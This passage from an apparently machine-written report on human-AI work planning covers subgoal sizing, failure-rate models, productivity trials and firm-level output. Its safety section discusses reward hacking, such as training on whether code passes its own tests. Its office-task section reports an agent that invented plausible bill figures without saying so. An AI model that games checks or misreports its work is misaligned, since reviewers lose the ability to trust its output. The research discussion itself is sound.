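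In those 22 minutes, the faster AI does what the slower AI would do in 3.6 hours, so each subgoal now contains almost three times as much work. If the developer kept the subgoals' contents the same, the project would finish only five times as fast. Even with an AI that worked instantly, the project would finish only about 32 times as fast, and each subgoal would then contain 11.5 hours of the slower AI's work.

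The model minimizes the time that one worker's project takes, but a developer with many workers may care more about saving attention. If the whole 10-minute review requires the developer's attention, each hour of useful work takes (c/L) × e^(λL) hours of it, which is lowest when L = 1/λ, or 11.5 hours. Moving from 1.3-hour subgoals to 11.5-hour ones would cut the attention needed for each useful hour from 8.6 minutes to 2.4. But the AI would fail 63% of the time and take 2.8 hours to produce an hour of useful work. The longer subgoals could still be worthwhile if running the AI is cheap.

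The model leaves out the extra time needed to read larger results, but including it hardly changes the best size. If each hour of the AI's work adds 10 minutes of reading, the best subgoal shrinks only from 78 minutes to 73, although the overhead rises to 45%. The model also assumes that everything must be redone after a failure, which is probably too pessimistic. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports that, across 627 tasks, people made or requested substantive revisions to the AI's main output in 56.5% of tasks and rejected it entirely in only 1.0%. If repairing a faulty result takes less time than starting again, larger subgoals become more attractive. However, reviewers miss some errors and can miss more in a larger result, which favours smaller subgoals.

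### Whether errors come at a constant rate

The constant failure rate comes from Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which analyzed METR's results for AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. Success rates fell with task length roughly as they would if an agent had the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with length measured by how long a human would take. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the length of task it completes half the time.

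Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To succeed 80% of the time, it needs tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time, and to succeed 99% of the time, about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in those results, succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks, so it should have succeeded 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close given how noisy the data are. Ord suggested that long tasks may consist of many subtasks, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering after failing one.

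Ord measures half-lives in human working time, but the formula for subgoal size uses the AI's own working time. If an AI has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person 8 hours, and the task takes the AI one hour, its half-life in the formula is one hour. With a 10-minute review, its best subgoal is then 25 minutes long and the overhead is 87%.

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepts a newer analysis that fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve. Its shape parameter, k, is 1 if the failure rate is constant, below 1 if the rate falls during a task and above 1 if it rises. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. If the rate does fall, an agent that gets through the beginning of a task would be less likely to fail later, and short tasks would be riskier than a half-life suggests.

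*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that that conclusion doesn't follow from this kind of data. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure in every hour and the other half carry a 5% risk. Across all tasks, 27.5% of runs fail in the first hour, and about 20.5% of the remaining runs fail in the second. The risk is constant for each kind of task, but it seems to fall overall because many runs on the harder tasks have already failed. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the first paper.

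Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. In the example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 57.6%, the same as the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. The two chances are equal whenever the failure rate is constant within each task and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If the failure rate falls during a task, one two-hour run is more likely to succeed than two one-hour runs are to both succeed, and if the rate rises, it is less likely.

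Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. In the older release, the evidence pointed to a rising rate for the five strongest models. In the newer release, the results depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. An apparent rise could also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a human needs. Settling the question would require experiments with the same task at several lengths.

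The dispute over how errors accumulate affects the best subgoal size less than it affects the overhead, which is the extra time spent on reviews and rework. With a 10-minute review and a 50% chance of success on an 8-hour subgoal, the best size is 1.1 hours if k is 0.6, 1.3 hours if k is 1 and 1.9 hours if k is 2. The overhead at those sizes is 42%, 26% and 13%. A developer who is unsure of k can still choose a sensible size, but can't predict the overhead.

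If the failure rate falls as an agent works, it may also be better not to split the work at all. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that dividing a long plan among several agents is strictly worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts again at the high early failure rate. With k at 0.6, eight one-hour pieces would all succeed at the first attempt only 20% of the time, compared with 50% for a single 8-hour task. But if someone checks each piece and the AI redoes only the failures, the eight pieces take 11.4 hours on average, including reviews. Retrying the whole task takes 16.3 hours, so on these numbers splitting the work helps only if someone checks the pieces.

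### How to space the reviews

The formula gives every subgoal the same size. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) asked when a person with time for only a few reviews should do them. In their model, an AI builds something in stages without fully knowing what the person wants, and its expected error grows with the number of stages since the last review. A review reduces the error in the work it covers, but later reviews take more effort because the person has to read everything so far.

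If every review took the same effort, nearly even spacing would be best. Suppose the error in each stage equals the number of stages since the last review. Over six stages, two gaps of three give a total error of 12 (1 + 2 + 3, twice), while gaps of one and five give 16.

When later reviews cost more, the gaps between reviews should be shorter at the start. Suppose someone plans reviews after stages 4 and 6, leaving gaps of four stages and two. Swapping the gaps moves the reviews to stages 2 and 6. The total error stays the same because the gap lengths do, but the first review now covers two stages of work instead of four. The same swap improves any schedule in which a gap is longer than the next one, so in the best schedule the gaps never shrink. If review costs rise steeply enough, the best schedule puts all the reviews at the very beginning. The theorem doesn't cover the stretch after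 the last review.

Luo and Ding tested six schedules on two kinds of work, each with ten stages. In the first, an AI wrote the related-work sections of 40 research papers from their titles and abstracts. In the second, it built ten web pages from short prompts. AI models also played the human reviewer and the judge. The reviewer could see the real section or a full design brief, and the judge scored the results from 1 to 10. Luo and Ding measured the amount of reading by the length of text read for the papers and by the sum of the stage numbers for the web pages.

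| Reviews after stages | Paper score | Text read, in tokens | Web page score | Web page cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

Any schedule of three reviews was much better than no reviews, but the experiments give less evidence about how to space them. On the papers, the five reviewed schedules scored within 0.2 points of one another, about the size of the standard errors. Only the last schedule breaks the theorem's rule, because it has a gap that shrinks. It cost the most in both experiments, but scored as well as the others on papers and better than the earliest schedule on web pages. These results support reviewing early mainly because it costs less, and Luo and Ding built that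 advantage into the cost of the web pages.

The rule also depends on the reviewer rereading the whole product each time. A developer who reads only what has changed since the last review has little reason to lengthen the gaps between reviews. Early reviews can also catch errors before they cause visible symptoms. In the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an early error typically produced its first visible symptom two-thirds of a run later, so a developer who waits for something to look wrong will usually find the error late.

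### When a plan has too many steps

A person who divides work into small subgoals also imposes more stopping points, which may not suit the AI. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this without human reviewers in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*. A harness is the software and instructions that guide an agent through a task. The researchers gave the same agent workflows of one to ten subgoals for tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult jobs done by typing commands. The pass rate rose as the number of subgoals increased to six, then fell.

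They argue that each subgoal should match the progress the agent can reliably make before stopping. In a simulation, an agent had to reach a total of 100 by adding numbers, and a subgoal counted as complete if the agent came within two of it. Four subgoals of 25 gave the agent four chances to be slightly off, but with many small subgoals these errors accumulated, and some subgoals were smaller than the agent's natural steps. The best number of subgoals differed between agents with different step sizes.

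Extra instructions can also do harm if they are wrong. In a chart-reading task, the agent invented answers about 35% of the time regardless of how many instructions it received, as long as they fit the evidence. As the researchers added instructions that didn't fit, the rate rose from 20% to nearly 90%. A planner who specifies every small step has more chances to give such an instruction.

It may sometimes be better to specify only the first steps. For one Terminal-Bench task, which involved scheduling requests to a language model, the researchers wrote a ten-step workflow. An agent that had to follow all ten steps kept revising its intermediate decisions and never reached a solution. When given only the first three (read the inputs, find the feasible sizes and choose shared shapes), the agent planned the rest itself and finished. This single task shows that a full plan can get in the way,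 but not how often it does. In the simulation, the best number of steps to specify was lower for stronger agents. In general, another step is worth specifying only if it lowers the risk in the remaining work by more than the risk it adds.

All these workflows were fixed in advance, and nobody looked at the results between steps. The planning loop avoids part of the problem because the developer can drop a step that turns out to be unnecessary. But the developer can still choose a subgoal that ends at a poor stopping point, such as a half-finished database change that leaves the shop's tests failing. A subgoal is easier for both the developer and the AI to finish if it ends with something the developer can run and inspect.

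### The sizes people choose

People usually keep subgoals small. The median turn in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy was 45 seconds, far shorter than the subgoals in the table. With a half-life of 8 hours, a 45-second subgoal would be best only if a review took about a twentieth of a second, so reliability alone can't explain such short turns. Many are probably quick questions or small corrections, and one subgoal may take several turns.

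Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell slightly. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, along with better models. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

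Experienced users also let Claude Code act without any approvals more often, in over 40% of sessions among people with 750 sessions, compared with about 20% among those with fewer than 50. But they interrupted it more often too, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving every action and started watching for trouble, though they may also have taken on harder tasks. Their most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches, and on the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. The AI therefore sets some of the boundaries between subgoals, by stopping when it reaches a decision for the user to make.

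Companies that build agents for others set tighter limits. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production*, 68% of 60 deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The teams said they limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, the AI's planning was unpredictable and they needed quick responses. The survey drew heavily on the researchers' professional networks and ran from July to October 2025, so it is out of date as a measure of what agents can do, but it is better evidence of what companies were prepared to rely on.

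Newer figures show larger requests. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, 80.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had, by May 2026, made at least one request estimated to take a person more than 30 minutes. The share was 70.2% for requests of over an hour and 25.6% for requests of over eight hours. One large request is enough for a user to be counted, so a typical request could still be small.

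In Anthropic's later study of Claude Code sessions, Claude took about 8 actions per prompt when the user made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. Claude also took more actions per prompt for users who knew the subject well (12) than for novices (5). People who can specify a task precisely can apparently give the AI more of it at once.

Large requests still need people to intervene. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports on agents that OpenAI's researchers used between January and August 2026. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and the agents seldom did high-level planning. If all those interventions were necessary, fewer than half of tasks of that length would have succeeded without help, which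 would put the agents' half-life at less than eight hours of human work.

People mostly helped the AI by giving it information. Participants in *Atria Dawn* recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks, and 76% of the tasks moved forward because a person intervened. In 35% of tasks the person added context or clarified a requirement, and in another 35% the person diagnosed the problem or changed the method. People took over the work in only 0.7%. These are recollections, but they suggest that answering an interruption can take much less work than dealing with a failed subgoal. A developer who gives the AI a large task and answers questions as they come up can keep some of the benefit of small subgoals without a full review after each one.

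### When a subgoal is too large for the safety argument

The safety case for short horizons contains two worries that imply very different limits on subgoal length. Barak and Edelman were concerned with goals pursued over years, so by their standard a subgoal that takes a week may still be short.

MONA limits subgoal size much more strictly, because it doesn't prevent hacks that fit inside a single step. In the experiment where a model wrote tests and then code to pass them, MONA worked by rewarding the two separately. If a developer's company makes "write the tests and the code" a single subgoal and trains the AI on whether the finished code passes, that protection is lost, whether the work takes a minute or a day.

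It is therefore better to limit a subgoal by what the reviewer can judge than by how long it runs. A subgoal is too large if the reviewer sees only the final result and an early action can make that result look better without being good in itself. By this test, even ten actions may be too many, and a 78-minute subgoal might contain very roughly a thousand actions at the pace of ordinary Claude Code turns. The results from MONA's grid game suggest that protection weakens gradually as horizons lengthen, but researchers would need to repeat the comparison on real software projects to know how quickly it weakens there.

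In deployment, the size of a subgoal also determines how far the AI can pursue a bad strategy before anyone checks, and how much of the planning the developer still does. If the AI chooses a hundred intermediate steps within one subgoal, it has made most of the plan, even though the developer is still nominally the planner.

Anthropic argues that people can oversee larger pieces of work by watching and stepping in when necessary, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells an agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though people's habit of approving requests without reading them supports it. Watching helps if the developer can recognize trouble as it happens, so it helps less against a hack whose steps each look harmless.

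Keeping subgoals small for safety also lengthens a project by a larger proportion as AI gets faster. Suppose a company limits each subgoal to what the slower worker in the table does in 15 minutes. If each review takes 10 minutes, that worker's project takes 35% longer than it would with subgoals of the best size. The worker that is ten times as fast finishes each subgoal in 90 seconds but still waits 10 minutes for review, so its project takes nearly four times as long as it would with subgoals of the best size for it. This gives the company a much stronger reason to abandon the limit.

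## Experiments on individual workers who direct AI

Researchers can measure how much an AI adds by comparing a person who directs it with the same person working without AI. They can measure how much the person helps or hinders by comparing the two together with the AI working alone. Most trials have made only the first comparison, and the best-known ones studied software developers.

### Coding trials from 2022 to 2026

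Early versions of GitHub Copilot were autocomplete tools that suggested lines of code or whole functions while a programmer typed. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested one in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. They hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 and gave Copilot to 45 of them at random. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript. The researchers supplied the specification and 12 tests that the server had to pass, and paid more for faster work.

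The 35 people who finished with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and the 35 who finished without it took 161. That is 56% less time, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 21% to 89%. Three of the four researchers worked at GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. The researchers didn't assess code quality beyond the tests.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials of Copilot on ordinary work at Microsoft (September 2022 to April 2023), Accenture (July to December 2023) and an unnamed electronics manufacturer (September and October 2023). The companies gave access to randomly chosen developers or teams, and the analysis covered 4,867 developers. Those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests (proposed code changes) per week. If they worked the same hours, each pull request took about 21% less time.

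This estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%, and only Microsoft's result was statistically significant alone. Many developers ignored the tool, and only 8.5% of eligible developers at Microsoft signed up in the first two weeks. Accenture had abandoned another trial after layoffs removed 42% of the participants, and including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%. The evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the work after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture the code compiled less often.

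METR's 2025 trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found an effect in the opposite direction. Its 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

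Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The freelancers in the first Copilot experiment had instead underestimated the benefit, guessing a 35% gain. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, including the projects' high quality standards and the developers' limited practice with the tools, and found evidence that five contributed.

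METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks in which developers could use AI took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. The intervals ran from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

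The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help substantially, and 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most. These gains are much smaller than those people report. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR doubted that the gains were this large, partly because its own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

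### Why the results changed

The studies differed in their tasks, developers and measures, so the change from a 56% saving to a 19% slowdown doesn't mean that AI tools got worse between 2022 and 2025. The web server was a small, self-contained job of a kind that appears often in AI training data. METR's developers worked on large projects they already knew well, which left less for an AI to add. The company trials found larger gains among less experienced developers, and METR had recruited very experienced ones. The company trials also counted pull requests, and Becker and colleagues point out that this number can rise because developers split the same work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues expected the typical size of a pull request to stay fairly stable within a company.

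The change between METR's two trials is more informative, because ten developers took part in both. The estimates went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup. That difference is about 2.3 standard errors if we treat the estimates as independent, which is too large to dismiss as noise, though the first estimate covers all 16 of the original developers. During 2025 many open-source developers began using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which do more of a task without help. The returning developers had probably also become better at using AI. The trials can't separate these causes, because METR didn't randomize the tools or the developers' experience.

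METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit of AI, because developers increasingly refused to work without it. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers lost less money by turning down all or part of the trial.

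The first trial had the same problem to some extent. One of its participants wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had not submitted tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. They also left out large, open-ended work because it was harder to describe as a neat task.

Agents also make it harder to measure how long a task takes. Some developers in the second trial worked on something else while an agent ran. If a subgoal takes 30 minutes of machine time and 5 minutes of attention, a developer could reasonably report either 35 minutes or 5. Reporting 35 could make the agent look useless even if the developer finished another job while it ran. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and trials in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing.

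### Office tasks with and without a person

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) included AI working alone as one condition in a wider study of computer work. The study used 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records or making a company's web page. Three experienced freelancers did each task with whatever tools they liked, for 48 human attempts in total. Four agents also attempted all 16 tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.

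On the tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time than people, making them about 8.5 times as fast. The paper describes the agents as 88.3% to 96.6% faster, but the 96.6% figure is the reduction in the number of actions, such as clicks and keystrokes. A freelancer cost $24.79 per task on average, while OpenHands cost $2.39 with Claude and $0.94 with GPT-4o, savings of 90.4% and 96.2%.

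The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, and some of their failures were hard to spot. One agent couldn't read the amounts on scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble reading the company reports it had received and searched the web for other copies. People also did useful work nobody had asked for. Two of the three who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets, while every agent's version worked only on a laptop.

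People and agents shared 83% of their main steps, almost always in the same order. The agents therefore seem to have done worse mainly because they carried out steps badly, not because they chose the wrong ones. But the instructions already stated what to produce, so neither people nor agents had much to plan beyond the order of the steps.

People used AI tools in 24.5% of the human attempts. Three-quarters of those who used AI gave it a particular step in their usual process, such as suggesting ideas for a logo, and they worked 24.3% faster than people who used no AI. The rest relied on AI for the whole task and were 17.7% slower. Their work shifted from making things to reviewing and debugging what the AI had made, which often took longer than doing the task by hand.

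These two figures are weaker evidence than they look. A quarter of 48 attempts is about 12, so the speedup rests on about nine attempts and the slowdown on about three. People also chose how to use AI, and Wang and colleagues think that those who handed over whole tasks tended to know less about the work, which may explain part of the slowdown.

An agent that works much faster than a person can still slow that person down. Suppose a task takes a person 100 minutes and an agent 12, but half of the agent's results are so poor that the person has to start again. If the person waits for the agent and checking catches every bad result, the task takes 12 minutes, plus the checking, plus an average of 50 minutes of rework. Delegating therefore saves time only if checking takes less than 38 minutes. Finding a made-up number in a spreadsheet could easily take longer, because the person may have to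 compare every entry with the original bills.

Wang and colleagues also tried dividing a data-analysis task between a person and the agent Manus according to what each did well. Manus had failed the task because it got stuck finding the right files. When a person collected the files first, the agent completed the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This was one demonstration on a task the agent had already failed, so the researchers knew where it needed help, whereas a planner assigning new work has to guess.

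### When a team beats its better member

If a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, the AI working alone might still have done better than both. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that had tested all three. The experiments came out between January 2020 and June 2023 and supplied 370 comparisons. The researchers measured the advantage of working together as

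(team's score − better of the two scores alone) / standard deviation

with a small correction for sample size. On average it was −0.23, so the teams did worse than whichever of the person and the AI was better alone. Compared with only the person, the teams did better, by 0.64 standard deviations.

When people working alone outperformed the AI, human-AI teams beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, teams fell short of the AI by 0.54. The table illustrates this difference with two tasks from one of the experiments, in which people saw the AI's answer before deciding. It also includes a newer test of coding. All figures are percentages of correct answers or solved tasks.

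| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Coding tasks chosen to defeat AI | 19 | 0.7 | 31 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the AI, while people who are worse at it override the AI's correct answers. If so, and if AI becomes better than people at choosing subgoals, human planners could make results worse by overriding its correct choices.

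However, in more than 95% of the systems tested, the person made the final decision with input from the AI, rather than choosing subgoals for an AI worker. Most of the tasks also involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and on these, teams lost 0.27 standard deviations. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, teams gained 0.19 standard deviations, but this was not significantly different from zero. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Teams in those experiments gained an average of 0.22 standard deviations, which could also be due to chance.

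Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since automated their review and limited it to generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents found and read the studies, and by October 26 they had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. Excluding outlying experiments reduces this gap to 0.20. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which is encouraging for the planning loop, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

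Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, about 9%, included AI working alone. The review also includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so many of the systems in it are probably well behind current ones. Its averages mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, so a company can't use them to estimate how much time or money a human planner would require.

The coding figures in the table come from *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 45 students and recent graduates each worked on four tasks, two with Copilot's agent and two without AI, and had an hour for each task. The AI in the table was Claude Sonnet 4, the best of five models available in Copilot in July 2025. Participants solved 31% of the tasks with AI and 19% without it, and they were faster with AI.

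Claude's score alone is little evidence of how much people contribute to ordinary software work, because Luo and colleagues chose tasks that were nearly impossible for AI. They accepted a type of task only if a standard model solved at most 5% of examples and other leading models at most 10%. They also made the tasks tedious to do by hand. The result shows that directing an AI can let people solve more of these tasks, but the researchers acknowledge that newer models may solve some of them alone.

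The AI also did some of the planning in the same experiment. 51% of participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed, such as another algorithm. Twelve of the 15 best performers said they had done this. A company that required people to work out every approach themselves might lose some of the gain that this experiment measured.

### The missing comparison

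A typical trial measures

(value when a person directs AI) − (value when a person works without AI)

but the cost of keeping humans as planners is

(value when AI plans for AI) − (value when a person plans for AI)

Suppose a person scores 50 without AI and 70 when directing one. A trial comparing these scores would measure a gain of 20, whether the AI would have scored 60 or 85 by planning for itself. But the person's direction adds 10 points in the first case and lowers the score by 15 in the second.

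Many trials also leave participants little to plan. Peng and colleagues specified the web server and its tests. METR's developers chose their own tasks, but they had to define them before the draw, so that access to AI couldn't affect what counted as a task. This makes the timing fairer, but a trial that fixes tasks in advance can't measure the gain or loss from choosing different work. Some developers in the second METR trial said they now took on different kinds of tasks because agents were good at them.

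Researchers have also rarely studied one person directing many AI workers. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that almost all the productivity studies it reviews tested individual developers with a single assistant. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that research on the agents themselves tends to leave people out. They call for measuring how well people can steer an agent and verify its work, as well as whether the agent finishes the task.

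*Plan-Then-Execute* varied how much people took part in planning, but those people were editing a plan drafted by an AI. *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (Hu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the missing comparison by putting either a person or an AI in charge of the same AI worker. "Vibe coding" means programming by describing what you want instead of writing code. The task was to produce code that reproduces a picture of an animal. In each of 15 rounds, an instructor compared the latest version with the target and told GPT-5, the worker, what to change. A selector then kept either the new version or the previous one. The researchers ran 20 experiments with 737 people, some of whom only rated how closely the drawings matched their targets.

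After the first round, drawings made under human and AI direction received similar ratings. The human-led drawings then improved, while those led by GPT-5 got worse. The table gives average ratings over the last three rounds for each combination of instructor and selector. The all-human and all-AI figures are calculated from published differences.

| Instructor | Human selector | AI selector |
|---|---|---|
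| Human | 2.70 | 2.88 |
| AI | 2.27 | 1.68 |

Replacing the AI instructor with a person raised the rating by 1.20 when an AI selected which version to keep. With a person giving the instructions, using an AI instead of a person as the selector made no significant difference to the rating. In this task, people were therefore most useful in deciding what to change next, which is the planner's job, and an AI could take over part of the checking.

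People's instructions averaged about 18 words and concentrated on what needed to change, while GPT-5's were about 755 words long and mostly described the picture in detail. Limiting GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words did not help, so length alone wasn't the problem. The rating also fell, from 2.70 to 2.23, when an AI took over both roles in a random quarter of the rounds.

The human advantage may not last or carry over to other work. When Claude Opus 4.5 replaced GPT-5 as both instructor and selector, the rating rose from 1.68 to 2.25, closing more than half of the gap with the all-human combination. The task also depended heavily on vision. When GPT-5 rated the drawings, it hardly distinguished the human-led ones from the AI-led ones, so it may have given poor instructions because it couldn't see what was wrong.

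No one in this experiment had to decide what was worth making, either. It was as if the developer at the online shop had received a finished example of the spreadsheet and had to tell the AI how to match it. A test would include that decision if people and AI planners chose the projects themselves. It should also limit their time instead of their rounds. An AI planner could complete many more rounds than a person in an afternoon, although extra rounds would not have helped GPT-5, whose drawings got worse as the rounds went on.

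## Why faster coding has not produced as much finished software

Trials that time one developer on one task usually end when the code works. At the online shop, someone still has to review the download feature before customers can use it. If that person is busy, code finished an hour sooner may just wait an hour longer for review. Researchers have to follow the work through the whole firm to find out how much of the gain reaches customers.

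### Code and finished work at hundreds of firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the economists Chen and Stratton (2026), uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The August version covers about 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar meetings, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

The firms adopted AI tools at different times, which allowed a staggered difference-in-differences design. In its simplest form, the estimate is

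(change at firms that adopted) − (change over the same months at firms that had not)

If one firm goes from 100 pull requests a week to 130 after adopting agents, while a firm without them goes from 100 to 107, the estimated effect is 23 pull requests a week. The method assumes that pull requests at both firms would have changed by similar amounts without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption by different amounts at different firms, for reasons unrelated to growth. That is plausible, but a firm that buys agents because it is about to start a large project would break the assumption.

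After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits (saved sets of changes) by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Earlier AI assistants, which mainly suggested code, had much smaller effects.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues in Jira, a program teams use to track tasks. A team resolves an issue once its code is in use. They also counted completed epics, which are whole projects or features. Neither measure rose significantly after firms adopted agents, and the estimates ruled out an output increase of more than 12%. Larger issues could have hidden a gain, so Chen and Stratton also predicted how long each issue would take an engineer, and found that the average predicted time didn't change.

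Firms don't seem to have used the gain to cut staff either. The estimates ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, although engineering employment could have fallen by as much as 13.8%. Meanwhile, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper on November 14. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that the new version covers 655 firms through August 2026. Lines of code now rise by 44%, pull requests by 35.7%, and resolved issues by 13.7%, though the last increase is of borderline statistical significance. Changes wait about 60% longer for a reviewer, and reviews take about 58% longer.

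The new estimate for finished work is higher than the August version's upper limit. Agents may have improved, firms may have learned to use them, or the change in the sample may explain the difference. The claim that agents produce no measurable increase in finished work is no longer safe, but the increase is still less than a third of the increase in code.

### Individual developers and a company that doubled its output

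In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers in the same year might have been using AI privately. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by only 30%.

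The third study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a single software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

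| Increase | GitHub developers | Firms, August version | Firms, November version | One company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,630% | 30% | 44% | 138% |
| Commits | 180% | 20% | not given | 90% |
| Pull requests | 150% | 23% | 36% | 109% |
| Finished work | 30% (releases) | not significant | 14%, borderline (issues) | not measured |

The last column shows how much output per developer changed, but AI may not have caused all of that change. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues put the gain from AI at about 46%. Other methods gave smaller estimates, one of which was not statistically significant. The company also suited AI unusually well, with no limits on tool use and many new projects. In code begun before 2022, the estimated gain from adoption was only 12% and was not statistically significant.

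Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but doesn't rule out defective changes that nobody reversed or code that will be hard to maintain.

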